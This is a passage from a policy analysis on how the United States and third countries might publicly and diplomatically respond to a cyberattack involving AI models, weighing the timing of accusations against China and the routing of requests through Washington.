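Timing would matter most for American officials' public statements. If the president accused China on the first evening, Chinese officials would gain nothing by answering the questions, and a helpful answer might look like a confession. China's response during COVID-19 offers some support for waiting, since it rejected Australia's request for an inquiry but backed a neutral one from more than 130 countries. The United States could truthfully say that it had identified the tool, was looking for the attacker and had asked several governments for help, including China's. It could still accuse China later if the evidence supported doing so.

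The hospital in the original case was in neither country, so its government would not be part of a channel between Washington and Beijing. South Korea would also have been left out after the attacks on its banks, although the attacker had used both American and Chinese models. A government in this position could ask China directly or ask the United States to pass on a message. An American ally would probably get a faster answer by going through the United States, but Beijing might then see the complaint as part of its rivalry with Washington.
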